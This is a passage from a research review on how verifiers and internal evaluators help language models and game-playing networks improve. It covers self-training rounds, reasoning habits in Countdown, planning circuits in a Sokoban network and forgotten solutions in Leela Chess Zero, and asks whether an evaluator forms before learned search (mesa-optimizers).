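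Both results fit the explanation but could have other causes. Two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve. Under the word-counting rule, the reward model had no access to the human summary of a text it hadn't seen, so it may just have judged summaries poorly. Reward models much smaller than the generator also selected summaries about as well as large ones. Swamy and colleagues take this as evidence that judging summaries is simple, but the small models may equally have relied on the coarse heuristics that Cobbe and colleagues suspected. Swamy and colleagues don't measure how complex either function is inside the networks, and suggest this as future work.

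### How selection teaches the producer

Selection moves a judge's knowledge into the producer because the producer trains on the answers that the judge accepts. Weng's babysitting pay, from the section on measurement, shows how. The model wrote $10 three times, $6 once and $8 once, and the verifier accepted two of the $10 solutions and the $8 one. If the model trains until it imitates the accepted answers perfectly, it will answer $10 two thirds of the time instead of 60%. It no longer needs a verifier to avoid $6, because its own probabilities now reflect the verifier's verdict. Song and colleagues summarise this as

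accuracy after training ≥ accuracy before + selection gain − imitation error

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, but it multiplies an answer's probability by exp(score/β) rather than keeping or discarding the answer. The parameter β controls how far the model may move from its starting point.

The producer also learns the verifier's mistakes. After training, the model answers $8 one third of the time, up from one fifth. It no longer produces the third $10 solution, which correctly worked out Weng's pay per minute, because the verifier wrongly rejected it. A second round gains nothing if the verifier gives the same verdicts, because it has already accepted all the remaining answers.

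Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of writing, judging and training on school maths with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The selection gain fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all model sizes. In the first round, the accuracy of the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models rose by more than the selection gain because they also learned the test's answer format, so that round overstated the benefit for them.

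How quickly the gains shrank depended on how the model judged answers. When it scored them by the probability of the word "Correct", the gain was nearly gone after one round. When it reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, the gains lasted longer. Song and colleagues found that the probability score pushes accuracy on a question close to 0% or 100% in a single round, while written reasoning improves accuracy slightly on most questions. Reasoning again can also produce a different verdict on the same answer, so later rounds can still help. If the verifier accepted 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones in every round, a model that started at 30% accuracy would reach 46%, 63% and then 77%. The real models stopped gaining much sooner, so their verdicts on the remaining answers must have become less useful.

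The variety of answers also shrank. Song and colleagues measured how often at least one of k attempts at a problem was correct. With few attempts, this rate rose from round to round. With many attempts, up to 128, it fell, so the trained model would miss some problems that the original would eventually have solved. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones. Jin and colleagues measured a tendency of models to accept their own mistakes, which would have this effect.

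Cobbe and colleagues had noticed a similar narrowing in a generator trained without a judge. As it trained for longer on the same solutions, its single best answer kept improving, but the chance that 100 attempts included a correct one fell. They stopped training it after two passes through the data so that the verifier would have enough different solutions to learn from.

Song and colleagues' cycle used no outside information, since the model graded its own work. *Learning to Self-Verify* checked each new batch of answers against an answer key, so the model could learn to reject mistakes it had previously accepted. But the model could learn nothing from the key about problems it always got wrong, because the researchers left those out of the training on verdicts.

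## Whether a judge is in place when search starts to form

Developers who train a verifier choose to add a judge. If training produces a search process that nobody designed, its judge must come from somewhere else, and it may have existed before the search. Hubinger and colleagues call an optimizer produced by training a mesa-optimizer. By their definition, it needs a part that scores options against an internal objective and a part that acts on the scores.

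### Building search one part at a time

Gradient descent computes the change to each weight as if the others stayed fixed, so a new part grows only if it helps in combination with the parts the network already has.

It is hard to see how search could start, because it needs both scores and a mechanism that uses them to choose. If neither part improves the output without the other, there is no gradient toward building either one.

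An evaluator that forms before search would solve this problem. Training a network to predict text or the result of a game may reward having an evaluator even without search. Once ordinary training has built the evaluator, the network only needs a way to choose answers by their scores, and even a weak way of choosing would improve its answers immediately.

A small extension of the two-attempt formula from the first section shows the effect. As before, p is the chance that one attempt is right, and q is the chance that the evaluator picks the right attempt when exactly one is right. Let e = q − ½ be the evaluator's advantage over guessing. Let s be the strength of selection, meaning the share of the time that the network follows the evaluator instead of picking an attempt at random. Then

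accuracy = p + 2p(1 − p) × s × e

Accuracy rises at a rate of 2p(1 − p)e as s increases, and at a rate of 2p(1 − p)s as e increases. If s and e are both zero, both rates are zero and neither part grows, even though the two together can add many percentage points, as in the first section's example. If p = 0.4 and prediction has already produced an evaluator with e = 0.2, raising s from zero to 0.1 adds about one percentage point.

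However, the network may lack more than a way to select an option. It also has to keep at least two options under consideration and match each score to the right one. But part of the selection mechanism may already exist, because a language model gives every possible next token a number and mostly writes tokens with high numbers. An evaluator could influence the choice by adding its score to an option's number, so training would only have to build that connection.

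### Growing together, or not searching at all

A network starts training with small random weights, so s and e are unlikely to be exactly zero. If both start at 0.01, each makes the other slightly useful, so both grow, slowly at first and then faster. At the rates given by the formula, s takes between three and four times as long to reach 0.2 as it would if e had been 0.2 from the start. An existing evaluator would therefore speed up the formation of search but would not be necessary for it.

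This calculation treats each part as a single number, but in a real network each would consist of many weights. That might make a useful accidental start rarer, because more weights have to fit together, or more common, because a large network contains many pairs of parts that could happen to fit.

A network could also do well without searching by learning many heuristics, which are rules of thumb that go straight from a pattern in the input to an output, such as "if a box is in line with a target, push it". In the formula, when s and e are zero, raising p by one point raises accuracy by one point. As long as training can still find better heuristics, it can improve the network without an evaluator, so search may only become worth building where heuristics stop helping.

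*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2026) cites evidence from Nikankin and colleagues that networks can do arithmetic through a collection of heuristics instead of a general method. Such a network still favours some options over others, but it does not compute a separate score to evaluate them.

### What an early evaluator has to do

An evaluator that gives search its start has to meet four conditions, and it has to meet them before the search forms:

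1. It exists, so something in the network's activations differs between good and bad options.
2. It is accurate on the network's own candidates, including the mistakes the network is most likely to make.
3. It is available while the choice is still open.
4. It affects the choice.

Evidence that a model meets one condition is often weak evidence that it meets the others. The models that could verify invented facts before they could produce them had some kind of judge, but the experiment did not test it on the models' own mistakes. Models did not use many of the error signals that probes found in them. A signal can also come too late, as it did in the maths models that had already named the wrong quantity and couldn't delete it.

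Researchers can test the first condition with probes and the second by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. They can test the third by finding the layer or token at which the signal appears. The fourth requires changing the signal and seeing whether the output changes. To find out whether the evaluator came before search, they would have to repeat these tests on copies of the network saved during training.

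### Checking in written reasoning

Models often write down their checks as they reason, so written reasoning is a convenient place to look for a judge. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* using Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

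Two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, went through the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Both started with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60% accuracy, compared with about 30% for Llama.

They then had another language model look for four habits in the written reasoning:

- verification, or checking a result
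- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working
- setting subgoals
- working backward from the target

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama did. Gandhi and colleagues argue that this difference mattered because reinforcement learning can only strengthen habits that appear in successful attempts. A Llama model with 70 billion weights showed more of these habits than the smaller one but still rarely backtracked.

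Qwen and Llama provide only one comparison, and they differ in many other ways. Stronger evidence comes from changing Llama's habits. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen habits, fine-tuned Llama on them, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or outperformed Qwen. Fine-tuning on examples with empty reasoning, or with placeholder text of the same length, left Llama at about 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone did not explain the improvement.

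Llama improved just as much when all the example solutions were wrong. A failed attempt can still show a model working out a total, comparing it with the target and trying something else. Llama could presumably already tell that 280 is too high for a much lower target. The examples may therefore have taught it to make this comparison regularly and act on it, as one would expect if a judge was already in place.

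An accurate checker could make search much more successful. If each attempt at a Countdown puzzle succeeds 5% of the time, 20 independent attempts with a perfect checker succeed 64% of the time. But if the checker accepts one in ten wrong attempts, the first attempt it accepts will be right only about a third of the time.

Gandhi and colleagues counted how often the models checked their work, but not how often the checks were right. Every set of examples with real reasoning also included backtracking, so the experiment can't show whether checking alone would have been enough. Countdown also makes judging unusually easy, because the model only has to compare two numbers.

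Pre-training can produce the same habits, at least when the text contains enough of them. Checking and backtracking were rare in 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text. The researchers then continued Llama's pre-training on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text, which another model had selected for the four habits and rewritten as questions, thoughts and answers. After reinforcement learning, this version of Llama performed about as well as Qwen. A version that trained on similar text without the habits improved much less.

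A model that reasons in writing can check a possible answer before committing to it, so the check can still affect its choice. It is harder to tell whether writing the check down is what makes the model try something else. Later in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks like "too high" and tried one combination after another until it reached the target. It presumably still compared each total with the target, but it no longer wrote the comparison down.

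Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, looked for this comparison inside a model. They trained it on Countdown with the method used for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The training made the model's reasoning follow nearly the same structure every time, so the checking step was easier to study.

Lee and colleagues found weights linked to words such as "success" and "incorrect", and found that checking relied mainly on certain attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Disabling as few as three heads stopped the model from verifying its answers. This is evidence that an internal judging mechanism affects what the model does. They describe the three heads as a necessary component of what may be a larger circuit.

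Similar attention heads were present in the base model, before reinforcement learning. This supports the idea that pre-training builds parts that later training can use for checking. But these heads bring earlier text forward, which also helps with ordinary prediction, for example when a name or number comes up again, and they may have done only that in the base model. To show that a judge was already in place, researchers would need to test whether the base model used these heads to tell its own right attempts from its wrong ones.

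### A network that plans how to push boxes

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, without being given the rules or a search procedure. The network runs its three layers three times for every move, so it can revise a plan before it acts.

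The researchers trained small probes to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. Similar probes predicted the network's own movements. Together, the predictions traced out a plan for the level.

They then changed the plan by adding the probes' directions to the network's activations. In levels with a short path and a long path, the network normally took the short one. With the change, it solved the level by the long path 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% with random directions. Redirecting a box worked 56% to 81% of the time. These results show that the plans affect what the network does.

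The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is less systematic. In some levels, it first planned an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the network planned a way around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it sometimes kept the old plan. These examples show that the network can revise a plan, but not how reliably it detects a bad one.

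A further test used levels in which the obvious first push would block the entrance to a corridor with another box at its far end. The network solved at least half the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps of standing still to do so when it was 14 squares long. This fits a search that spreads back from the far end of the corridor. However, any network that passes information from square to square would need more time for a longer corridor, so the result doesn't rule out a simpler method.

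Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. The plans became readable early, at about the same time as the network began to solve more levels when given extra time to think. Bush and colleagues did not separately measure when the network began to evaluate plans, and their results fit equally well with an evaluator that formed just before the rest of the search or with parts that developed together.

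*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how a similar network builds its plans. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, the numbers represent paths. A high number in a "box right" channel means that the network's plan includes pushing a box right from that square. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from the previous move reduced the share of levels solved by 58%, compared with 10% for the other 37.

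Some connections, called plan extension kernels, lengthen a path one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. A wall produces a negative number, which the same connections carry back along the path, weakening it so that an alternative can take its place. If two paths leave the same square in different directions, other connections let the stronger one suppress the weaker, a mechanism called winner-takes-all.

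The numbers in the channels serve as scores, since targets raise them, walls lower them and the network picks the highest one. Changing the negative numbers at a dead end to positive ones made the network plan a route through a wall. In a larger test on 512 levels, this kind of change stopped a bad path from weakening 85% of the time in the channels for later moves and 49% in those for the next few moves.

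The network uses the same scores to propose and evaluate paths. Each score represents both that a box might go a certain way and how promising that way is. The scores ignore path length, even though each move reduces the network's reward. The network usually chooses shorter paths only because they connect to the target first.

The researchers started the network with two unfinished paths to a target, one 13 squares long and the other seven. The network chose the longer path when both had two squares left to fill in, but switched to the shorter one when the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one two. When judging its own candidates, the network is good at rejecting blocked paths but can prefer a longer path to a shorter one.

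Taufeeque and colleagues say that plan extension and winner-takes-all selection emerged in distinct phases of training, but they give dates only for selection. For the channels that represent the next few moves of boxes, they measured the average strength of the connections from each direction to itself and to the other directions:

selection measure = (self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

This measure is +1 when each direction strengthens itself and weakens the others. For the first 10 million moves, both kinds of connection were close to zero and the measure was about −1. It then rose to +1 at 19 million moves, less than 1% of the 2 billion moves in training. The connections kept getting stronger after that, but the pattern stayed the same.

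The connections that extend a straight path also link a direction to itself, so they probably contribute to the "self" average. That average became positive in the same period that the connections between rival directions became negative, so extension and selection may have grown at about the same time, although an average over many connections could hide an earlier pattern. Neither result shows that an evaluator existed before the network began to propose paths.

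The training method did give this network another judge, an output trained to predict future reward. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that this output works mostly by counting active squares in the path channels. If so, this judge depends on the plan instead of helping to form it.

The researchers conclude that mesa-optimizers exist and give this network as an example. It clearly considers alternatives and picks between them, but it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition only if its scores, which rise near targets and fall near walls, count as an objective represented within the network. The scores match the goal of getting boxes onto targets, but not the full reward, which also favours doing so quickly.

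### A chess network that drops its own solution

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that follows AlphaZero's training method, so its network learns both to propose moves and to judge positions.

Sandmann and colleagues looked at which move the network would choose if its calculation stopped after each of its 15 layers. Its play generally got stronger from layer to layer. But in many chess puzzles with one clearly winning move, an earlier layer favoured that move and the final output did not. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

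In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's estimate of its chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. This is a generation-verification gap within a single network. The figure may be inflated, because the researchers kept only puzzles in which the network would play the rest of the winning line once given the correct moves before it. This favours puzzles in which the network understands the position after the correct move.

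The judge was accurate, but the network did not have its verdict on each move when choosing one. Getting that verdict requires making the move on the board and running the network again on the new position. Leela's search program does this for many moves, and with enough search it solves the forgotten puzzles. Engineers wrote that program, so this search did not develop inside the network.

The network also looks ahead within a single run. Probes could predict the player's next move in the winning line with up to 79% accuracy on forgotten puzzles and 90% on solved ones. In one puzzle, cutting a single link that carries information from that later move's square back to the first move's square lowered the probability of the correct first move from 5.8% to 1.0%. In 62% of the forgotten puzzles, cutting this link had a larger effect than cutting all 4,095 other links in the same attention head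 at once.

The look-ahead therefore favoured the correct move while the choice was still open, but other considerations outweighed it. The researchers found that the later layers put more weight on keeping the king safe and limiting the opponent's threats. Most of the forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead.

To test whether this preference was responsible, they changed the activations near the end of the network to reduce the weight it gave to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles, and its success rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. They conclude that learned preferences for safe play override solutions that the network has already found.

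The change may also have simply made the network more aggressive. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so this would help whether or not the network had already found the answer. After the change, the network solved 34% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than recover lost solutions. The network also failed 129 puzzles that it had previously solved.

Training adjusts the network's move probabilities to match the results of Leela's search program. When the researchers ran that program on the forgotten puzzles, it spent an average of 93% of its effort on the correct move, so these positions would have pushed the network towards the right answer if they had come up in training. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that such positions were too rare to correct a preference for safe play that usually works well.

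In the earlier formula's terms, the look-ahead gives the network an evaluator with a real advantage over guessing, but the strength of selection is too low in these positions. An evaluator can therefore meet all four conditions and still be outweighed by competing heuristics that help in most positions. Sandmann and colleagues examined finished networks, so their results don't show whether the look-ahead or the heuristics formed first.
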